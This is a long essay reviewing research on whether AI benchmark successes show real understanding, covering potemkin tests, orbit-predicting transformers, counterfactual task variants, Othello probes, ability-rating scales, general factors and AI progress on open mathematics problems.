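| Model | Misjudged examples | Failed to produce one | Failed to edit one | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
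| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The paper doubles its figures for misjudged examples and self-contradiction so that guessing counts as 100% instead of 50%. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong complains that this inflates the results. The complaint is fair for those two measures, but the critic also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which the paper hadn't doubled.

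The critic's main objection is that nobody gave the same questions to people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, as in Demski's comparison, but the critic still doubts that people would be wrong 20% to 30% of the time. That doubt seems reasonable for rhymes, though less so for psychological biases. The examples for biases included 40 posts by people asking an internet forum whether they were overreacting, and two people who both know what the sunk cost fallacy is might well disagree about whether a post shows it.

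Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about memorised definitions. They simulated a stricter exam, which a model passed only if it also judged several examples correctly. They found that models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

The self-contradiction column suggests that some of the problem was already going away. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hardly ever contradicted itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. Yet R1 did no better than the others at editing examples. Its own examples may have been easy, or its idea of the concepts may have been consistent but different from the graders'.

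A more automated test gave less encouraging results for the reasoning models. When a model got a question from a standard benchmark right, the testers had it write related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time across all models, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, but that assumes every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstanding. A model that was asked for a slightly wrong answer and wrote an acceptable one would also raise the figure.

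A correct definition from a 2024 model was therefore poor evidence that the model could use the concept reliably. The models still used the concepts much better than chance, so there was some ability behind the definitions. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models.

Unlike the potemkin tests, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares AI with people. We'd expect a person who is very good at persuading others to be good at working out what they think. In the study's persuasion task, random choices would succeed 10% of the time. When the testers revealed the other party's state of mind, OpenAI's o3 (2025) succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When the testers hid it, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%.

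Success at the easier version clearly didn't require the ability to find out what the other party thinks. It is less certain that o3 lacked that ability. If o3 could have asked the right questions but failed because it didn't, a sentence of advice in the prompt might have changed the result.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict where the planets would be before anyone knew what moved them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

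In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's laws. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models, using only lists of positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had never seen.

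Their test assumes that someone who already thinks in terms of forces needs very few examples to predict them. They trained the network a little further on the true force at 1% of the points on our own planets' orbits, then had it predict the force at the other points. Its predictions were poor. For comparison, they used a very simple method that was given each planet's true position, velocity and mass, and copied the forces from the two most similar known cases. It did well, so the examples contained enough information.

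They then repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't involve distance. The simple comparison method led to Newton's law every time.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network may not have been able to learn the masses from the orbits, although the force depends on them. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two true forces from each test system, so that only distance varied. A network they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed.

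Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the symbols, they got only a rough map, on which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't work out the gravitational force, which depends on them.

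Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They looked for known quantities in each network's internal activity using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity from that activity. R² measures how well the formula fits, with 1 being perfect.

| Past positions the network sees | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
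|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network that saw 100 past positions used Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse and continuing it, while one that saw only two used an approach closer to Newton's, based on the force. This shows that transformers can represent forces, though the design nearly guaranteed it. A network can work out the planet's velocity from two positions, and then it needs only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass, and they didn't check, as Vafa and colleagues had, whether their networks could use the force in a new task.

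Their result therefore weakens the conclusion about transformers but supports the conclusion about orbits. The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because its method was less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by their predictions would pick the one that fitted ellipses. Predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about gravity. Kepler had already shown this for people, so inferring ability from performance would have misled us here even without AI.

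Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to fill in the other 440 values, and mostly did badly, although the inverse-square law could be found from the data. In the paper's sample prompt, multiplying each outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives almost the same number.

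The experiment tests whether a model tries Newton's law without being told that the outcomes are forces. The models also had to write out hundreds of numbers in a fixed format, and the experiment used only five solar systems. Their failure looks like another potemkin, since they could presumably all recite the law, but these conditions might also explain it. We would learn more by telling the models in the prompt that the outcomes are forces. If they then succeeded, they had been able to use the law but hadn't applied it without that information.

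Successful predictions can also be a poor guide to whether an AI system has found the underlying law. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), an AI system investigates simulated universes with altered physics. In five universes with an unusual law of air resistance, its predictions passed the test every time, but it found the right exponent only once. In five where gravity weakened with roughly the 2.3 power of distance instead of the square, it found about the right exponent four times, but its long-range predictions passed only once. Judging the system by its predictions would have overestimated its knowledge of the law in the first set and underestimated it in the second. The numbers are small and the experiment was unfinished, with only 23 of 60 planned runs attempted.

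### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests by changing the conditions of tasks that models did well while keeping the reasoning the same. One test was addition in base nine, where 46 + 37 is 84 instead of 83 because you carry when a column reaches nine. The method is otherwise the same as in base ten, so a model that adds this way should manage both. In another test, models wrote programs in a version of Python that numbered list items from one instead of zero. In others, they judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, found chords on a guitar with unusual tuning, and reasoned logically from false premises.

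A model might do badly only because it overlooked the new rule. To check that the model had understood it, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to each test. For base nine, they asked for the next number after a given one, which shows whether the model carries in the right place. Few such experiments separate a misread prompt from a missing ability so directly, though Wu and colleagues had to rely on intuition to decide which questions were easier.

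Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of early 2023. On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than chance but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. They concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. Scores on the two versions were correlated, which fits the view that part of the skill carried over.

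People who have always added in base ten would also be slower in base nine at first and would sometimes carry at the wrong moment, but we wouldn't say that they can't really add. They would improve within minutes, and they could check their work. A drop in a model's score on the first attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a drop that persists when the model has some practice and time to reason.

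There is less evidence for newer models, and it comes from different tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examines two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by trial and error. On problems whose rules contradicted common knowledge, their accuracy fell from 64.20% to 36.00% and from 74.80% to 41.20%. In their written reasoning, they fell back on what they had memorised. Leading models are vastly larger, so these results are weak evidence about them.

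*The Illusion of What If* (2026) scores leading models of 2026 on open-ended answers about how the world would differ if some fact were changed. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms determine the consequences. Tracing the effects of an imaginary change through a whole society is much harder than adding in base nine, and many people would do it badly. To attribute the low scores to the imaginary premise, we'd need to compare them with scores on equally hard questions about the real world, as Wu and colleagues did with their pairs of tasks.

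Nobody seems to have rerun Wu's 11 tests on current models. GPT-6 Astra probably wouldn't have much trouble with swapped knights and bishops, given its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover for itself. The 2023 results would still show that a model could do the familiar tasks well with a partly specialised skill.

### Evidence from inside the models

A model can get every sum right without using anything like the schoolbook method. Vafa and colleagues cite Yaniv Nikankin and others (2024), who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. In a made-up example, one rule might place 46 + 37 in the eighties and another might give its last digit as 3. Together the rules give 83, although neither is a method for adding. Such a collection would be useless in base nine and unreliable for numbers much longer than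 those in training.

If that's how the models add, short sums don't require a grasp of addition. But finding heuristics in a model doesn't show that it lacks a general method. People also know by heart that 6 + 7 is 13 and use rules of thumb to check an answer, and they still have a general method for the cases their shortcuts don't cover.

Experiments with the board game Othello have produced evidence on both sides. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move can change the colour of many discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. This suggests that learning to continue a sequence can lead a network to represent whatever produced the sequence, which proponents of the missing update argument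 tend to doubt.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of use when they changed the internal board and the predicted moves changed accordingly. A probe's result also depends on what it is trained to detect. Vafa and colleagues point out that describing the discs as black and white gave different results from describing them relative to the player whose turn it was.

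Vafa and colleagues tested an Othello network in another way. They assigned a random label to each board and trained the network further on a few examples. If the network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for this, no better than an otherwise identical network with no prior Othello training, which scored 0.71. The Othello network scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the other network scored 0.84.

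They also found what the Othello networks tracked instead. When they trained one to draw the board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had retained enough of the board to work out the legal moves, which was all its original task required. This is unusually direct evidence of what a task requires, because it identifies what a system can leave out and still succeed.

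However, other results in the same paper support Li's interpretation. Vafa and colleagues trained their networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer already trained to predict Othello moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from scratch. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Although it failed the test with random labels, it had learned a lot from predicting moves that it could use on other tasks.

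Language models can sometimes go further and state a rule they have seen only through examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, models did this with an unnamed function, in the experiment that Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about. The models saw each input-output pair separately during training, and the prompt asking for the function's code included none of the pairs. No single pair contained the rule, so the models must have combined many of them.

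This is nearly the opposite of the orbit result, in which a network was trained on billions of positions and never arrived at the law. But the models had very different starting points. A language model has been trained on text about many functions and has to find the one that fits, whereas the orbit network started without the concept of a force. The results are compatible if models are much better at recognising a familiar concept in new data than at forming a new one, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen believes.

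*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar mixture. Models that had read only text represented colour words in an arrangement that matches how people perceive the colours. In another experiment, a model could extend a pattern of meanings to words it had no examples for. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole arrangement, but not when they scrambled it. Memorised pairs of words and meanings would not have worked after the rotation, and scrambling should not have mattered so much to a model that was merely good at learning arbitrary pairs.

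The overview also describes the "reversal curse". A model that has learned in training that A is B often can't infer that B is A. For example, it may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not name the celebrity when given the parent. Anyone who understood the sentence could do both, at least just after reading it. A model can therefore answer a question about a fact correctly without having stored the fact in a form that works in both directions.

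### When the test is at fault

Some reported failures can't be reproduced. Earlier versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on rules with chains of exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 cases right when it had little room to reason. A later revision withdrew the claim because none of the published code reproduced it and a careful rerun gave 11 out of 11. An observer who had lowered her estimate of what following rules requires, because she thought GPT-5.4 couldn't handle exceptions, would have had to reverse that change.

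The same paper reports a failure that better wording didn't fix. With two different prompts, instructions that made the models overlook fewer exceptions also made them apply exceptions where none existed. If a hint removes errors without adding new ones, the model had the ability and the original prompt failed to elicit it. Here the hints replaced one kind of error with another, which makes a missing ability more likely, although two prompts are too few to be sure.

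Formatting can also be a large problem. *TempoBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify the causes of an event in a simulated system. On one of its tasks, the scoring software could read only 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers. Counting the rest as reasoning failures would have badly underrated the model. But when the testers separated formatting errors from reasoning errors, the models' ranking didn't change, and the non-reasoning models' main mistake was still listing too many causes. A flaw in the scoring is a reason to redo the analysis, but correcting it may not change the conclusion.

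Successes in these experiments are more informative than failures. A model can hardly write the code of an unnamed function by accident, so even occasional success is good evidence of some ability. A failure has many possible explanations, and testers can exclude only those they think of. A failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability if the model passed an easy check like Wu's, if several prompts gave the same result, and if people who did as well as the model on the original task also did well on the follow-up. None of the experiments here meets all three conditions.

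Most published tests also involve models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the models in 12,668 papers with the best models available when the researchers ran their tests. The model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. That is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The tested model is usually even further behind by the time the paper is published.

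This matters more for conclusions about AI than for conclusions about tasks. If GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme without being able to use it reliably, then defining one doesn't require reliable use, even once every model can do both. One limited system that succeeds is enough to show this, as with the small networks that solved ARC puzzles. But a newer model may not succeed in the same limited way. To find out, researchers have to give it the follow-up task as well, and for most of these experiments nobody seems to have done that yet.

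## Measuring what tasks demand and what models share

A follow-up test checks one ability behind one success. Researchers have also tried to estimate the demands of thousands of questions and the abilities of many models, so that an observer doesn't have to interpret a success in isolation. One approach is to rate every question for the abilities it needs. Another is to use only the scores to check whether models that do better on one test also do better on the rest.

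### Rating the demands of a question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people think. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

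Zhou and colleagues give this example question, reworded here. If every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, what can we conclude about how A relates to E? GPT-4o rated questions like this on each scale separately. It read a description of the scale, with three sample questions for each level, then reasoned step by step and gave a whole number. The researchers suggest that this question might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

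They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and gave the same questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and calculated the model's success rate at each level. They then fitted a curve to these rates and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model with a logical ability of 3 would probably fail the question about A and E, and we could see why from its profile.

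The curve has the same shape as in the Rasch model, but the difficulties come from the ratings, not the models' results. This makes the ability score less sensitive to the choice of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the testers had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its percentage would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

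For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They measured the program's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they hadn't seen, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks they hadn't seen. A language model that the researchers trained on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.69 on unseen benchmarks. The ratings therefore help predict success on new material, though less so for the strongest model, o1, for which the program scored 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

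Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the same research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure seems to use the same 0-to-1 measure as the paper, which reports 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unseen ones. If so, 88% is not the share of predictions that were correct.

The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. Many benchmarks either required abilities that their designers hadn't mentioned or tested the intended ability over too narrow a range of difficulty. A set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning but also required considerable knowledge and other skills. Several tests of reasoning about time had questions of nearly the same difficulty, so they couldn't show the limit of a model's ability.

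In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team, named after the collection of rated questions, scored 14 benchmarks on how well their designers' claims matched what they measured. The best, a set of university science problems, got 40%, and nine got 0%. The scoring seems strict. The figures fit a formula that divides the number of abilities a benchmark was meant to measure and did measure by the total number it was meant to measure or did measure. A benchmark whose questions require the intended ability can apparently still get 0% if their range of difficulty is too narrow.

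This matters for the missing update because people often describe a success by the name of the test. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Whether someone concludes that the model can reason may therefore depend on which score they hear about. With the ratings, we can ask how much reasoning each test needs.

### Do all the scores rise together?

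People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe what the scores have in common as a general factor, and measure how much of the variation between people it explains. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, and there are n tests, the largest share that a single dimension can explain is:

share explained = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With ten unrelated tests, this is 10%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.62, it's 66%.

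*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found the same share for language models. In studies of people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even larger share, 75%, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

These figures don't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could complete on every test. Longer tests produce less noisy scores, which raises the correlations. A percentage score from 300 questions has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, compared with 9.1 points for 30 questions. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. They declined to call their factor artificial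 general intelligence, partly because they would expect such intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also treats its 75% figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a general factor on five benchmarks, plus a smaller one that separated basic arithmetic problems and short programming tasks from harder mathematics and science. That analysis included only 19 models, so adding a few more could easily change the second factor.

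The ADeLe Team blames this disagreement both on the changing set of models and on collections of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The set of models matters because factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a sample can do something, or none can, that ability explains none of the variation, so it doesn't appear as a factor. This criticism is correct, even though the ADeLe Team is promoting a rival method, and it is serious for anyone who wants to infer generality. If all the models lacked the ability to form new concepts, their scores could still rise together almost perfectly, and no factor would reveal what was missing.

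Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be uneven, though the same note argues that believing both is inconsistent. A general factor describes how models differ from each other, while unevenness usually means that a model is much better than people at some things and much worse at others. Every model could have the same uneven profile, with the newer ones ahead on everything.

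### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the tendency of scores to rise together to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score depends on its ability, the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope that reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty:

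expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The computer can still compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them. For example, if one benchmark has scores for models A and B, and another has scores for B and C, it can compare A with C through B.

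To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. By the formula, GPT-4 should score about 83% on WinoGrande, close to the 87.5% OpenAI reported. The published index uses the same approach with larger numbers.

This is close to how an observer divides a surprise between ability and difficulty, except that it uses all the scores at once. If a model does unexpectedly well on every benchmark, its estimated ability rises. If many models do unexpectedly well on one benchmark, its estimated difficulty falls. If a single model does unexpectedly well on a single benchmark, the other scores keep both estimates from changing much, and most of the surprise remains as error in the fit.

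The difficulty estimates also don't depend on what people find hard. This avoids the problem of judging a model by how rare its success would be among people, but the estimates don't show why a benchmark is easy or hard. A benchmark could be easy because it requires little general intelligence, or because the developers of all the models had plenty of suitable training data. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet.

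Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, and the errors in their formula's predictions show where such a number falls short. On a benchmark of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

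The index predicts performance outside the benchmarks. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so two measures of progress would correlate fairly well even if they depended on different abilities.

### A factor across models and an ability within one

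If every pupil in a school, from the youngest to the oldest, took the same tests of reading, arithmetic and geography, the scores would rise together. One factor would explain most of the variation, because older pupils have had more lessons in everything. It wouldn't follow that a single ability produces all three scores, or that teaching a pupil geography would improve her arithmetic.

Language models differ in a similar way. Larger models have usually trained on more data, and developers have fine-tuned newer ones on more kinds of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues note that Ilić and Gignac, among others, found a strong correlation between models' capabilities and the computing power used in their initial training.

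This could produce a general factor without a general ability. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common except that each improves with model size, which accounts for two-thirds of the variation in every score. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.67, and one factor explains 70% of the total variation. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappears, and the factor explains 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a factor can explain a larger share than Ilić and Gignac's without any common ability.

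The general factor in people has the same weakness in principle, since it also describes differences between individuals. But people's brains vary far less in size and experience than models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Researchers can test whether a system has an ability shared across tasks by improving one of its skills and checking whether others improve too. The results of Zhou and colleagues come close to such a test. Reasoning models, whose training concentrates on problems with checkable answers, did better than other models at logic and mathematics, as expected. They also did better at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people think, which surprised Zhou and colleagues. This is some evidence that the training strengthened an ability used in several kinds of task. However, only about 300 questions tested the understanding of other minds,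 and many such questions partly test logic because they require keeping track of who knows what. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Comparing models with people shows that their abilities are less even than a general factor can make them seem. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

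| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. A person who had learned calculus but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation would be rare. In GPT-5, having one ability is almost no evidence of having the other. Factor analysis of only these two models couldn't have found this gap, since both score zero for storage.

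Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength makes up for a weakness. A programmer who joins a project gradually learns and remembers how its code works. A model without long-term memory can instead reread all the code every time, if the code fits within the amount of text it can process at once. A model that often invents facts can look facts up instead with a search tool.

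These contortions are a reason to make the missing update about particular abilities. A model that can reread a large program in seconds may not need long-term memory to make good changes to it, so its success may not show that it has learned the program as a colleague would. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this rereading is expensive and fails when a job depends on days or weeks of experience. If so, a longer job would reveal the model's weak long-term memory.

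Adding up the points can also hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to averaging. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would compare a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. This would show whether the system is above the human median on all ten, and strength in mathematics wouldn't compensate for a poor memory.

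But a low total isn't always evidence against generality. A deaf and blind person would lose all 20 points for vision and hearing and some of the points for working memory and speed, but she would clearly still have general intelligence. GPT-4's zeros for vision and hearing are a poor guide to how well it could learn something new, and its zeros for on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory matter much more. Later models may also have closed some of GPT-5's gaps. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 got any points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra later had to do something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

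### Human assumptions in the scales

Zhou and colleagues chose their levels by estimating how many people would succeed. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. By that standard, level 4 seems too high for the question about A and E. The right answer is that nothing follows, and surely more than one person in 1,000 would give that answer.

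The raters mostly agreed with each other. Five of the paper's coauthors rated samples of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to the ratings they settled on after discussing their larger disagreements. This shows that people and GPT-4o understand the scales similarly, but they could share a mistaken idea of what a machine needs to answer the questions.

Accurate predictions don't rule out the possibility that logic questions require less of a machine than of a person. Suppose every logic question is two levels easier for language models than for people. A model whose true logical ability was level 3 would pass half the questions rated 5, so its ability would be measured as 5. The predictions would be just as accurate. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept all of Zhou's results and subtract two from both the ratings and the abilities.

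Rating mistakes that affect only some questions are easier to find. If syllogisms were two levels easier for models than rated, but other logic questions weren't, models would pass the syllogisms more often than their profiles predicted. Researchers would then have evidence for a missing update and could lower the ratings for syllogisms alone.

The choice of questions also limits what we can learn about generality from the scales. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, because a computer couldn't grade them reliably. Those tasks are similar to the ones Benson-Tilsen considers better signs of understanding. One scale covers forming new concepts, but only as far as questions with a single correct answer can test it. GPT-4o also had to rate how unusual a question was without seeing the other models' training data.

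We need systems that we know lack an ability to find out whether the whole scale for that ability is too high for machines. The tiny networks that solved ARC puzzles were such systems, but all 15 systems in Zhou's study were language models. Researchers could give the rated questions to programs built for a single kind of problem, such as logic solvers. If one of these programs correctly answered questions rated high for abstraction or critical thinking, those ratings would be too high for at least one kind of machine.

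## Results from research and paid work in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the questions in the tests above, open research problems have no known answers that a model could have read in its training data. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), mathematicians prize solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something both new and interesting. This also infers ability from performance, and the inference can fail if some open problems need less insight than mathematicians assumed.

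In 2023, Benson-Tilsen predicted that AI would not soon invent many interesting mathematical concepts, do insightful science on its own, or match the models of the day with 300 times less training data. AI would have to do more than solve a problem to prove him wrong. A reader questioning him asked about the next three years, which ended in the summer of 2026.

Inventing a new concept is different from finding a new proof, which may need only known concepts in a combination that nobody had tried. In the 19th century, for example, mathematicians noticed that the symmetries of a shape and the rearrangements of an equation's solutions follow the same few rules, and they called anything that follows those rules a "group". The definition proved nothing by itself, but mathematicians have used it ever since.

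Benson-Tilsen doesn't count every new definition either. A short program could print a long list of definitions by pairing up known properties of mathematical spaces, and he guesses that a few would be new and useful. He would be impressed by a model that was the first to produce a concept like curvature, or one that produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's at about the same rate.

### From contest problems to open ones

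In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The answers were new proofs of results that the organisers could already prove, and they required no new concepts.

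Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who responded to the medals by pointing out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was not clearly coming soon. One appeared 16 months later, but a newer model helped find it, so Litt may still have been right that the medals were weak evidence of research ability.

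FrontierMath Tier 4 was supposed to be closer to research. Mathematicians wrote its problems for Epoch AI, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The computer checks only the final answers, so the score doesn't show what kind of reasoning produced them.

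Epoch AI also tested models on open problems, and reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) that they solved 2 of 68 (3%) in a run with a fixed budget. Open problems would be harder on average than FrontierMath problems even if both needed exactly the same abilities, because a problem gets into FrontierMath only if a mathematician can supply the answer, and it stays on a list of open problems only if everyone who tried it has failed. The drop from 97.6% to 3% therefore doesn't establish a difference between applying ideas and having them.

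Some problems are open only because few people have tried them. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt judged from the solutions that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem. He expected a strong student to solve one in a couple of hours. This is a missing update about open problems as a class.

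Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that while working on one of Paul Erdős's problems, ChatGPT found a 2013 forum post in which Noam Elkies of Harvard had solved a similar one. ChatGPT's final proof differed from Elkies's in important ways and gave a more complete solution to a version of Erdős's problem. ChatGPT produced this new proof by recombining known ideas, as human mathematicians often do.

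When a reader asked whether solutions to open problems had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered "very little". He expects AI to do impressive things on problems that are "highly algebraic", by which he seems to mean problems that can be solved through skilled work with existing concepts. He thinks it is much harder for AI to invent concepts and then use them in further thinking. He admits that he could be wrong about how algebraic any particular problem is. His position is consistent, but it means that a solved problem, however famous, can't be strong evidence until someone has studied how the solution works.

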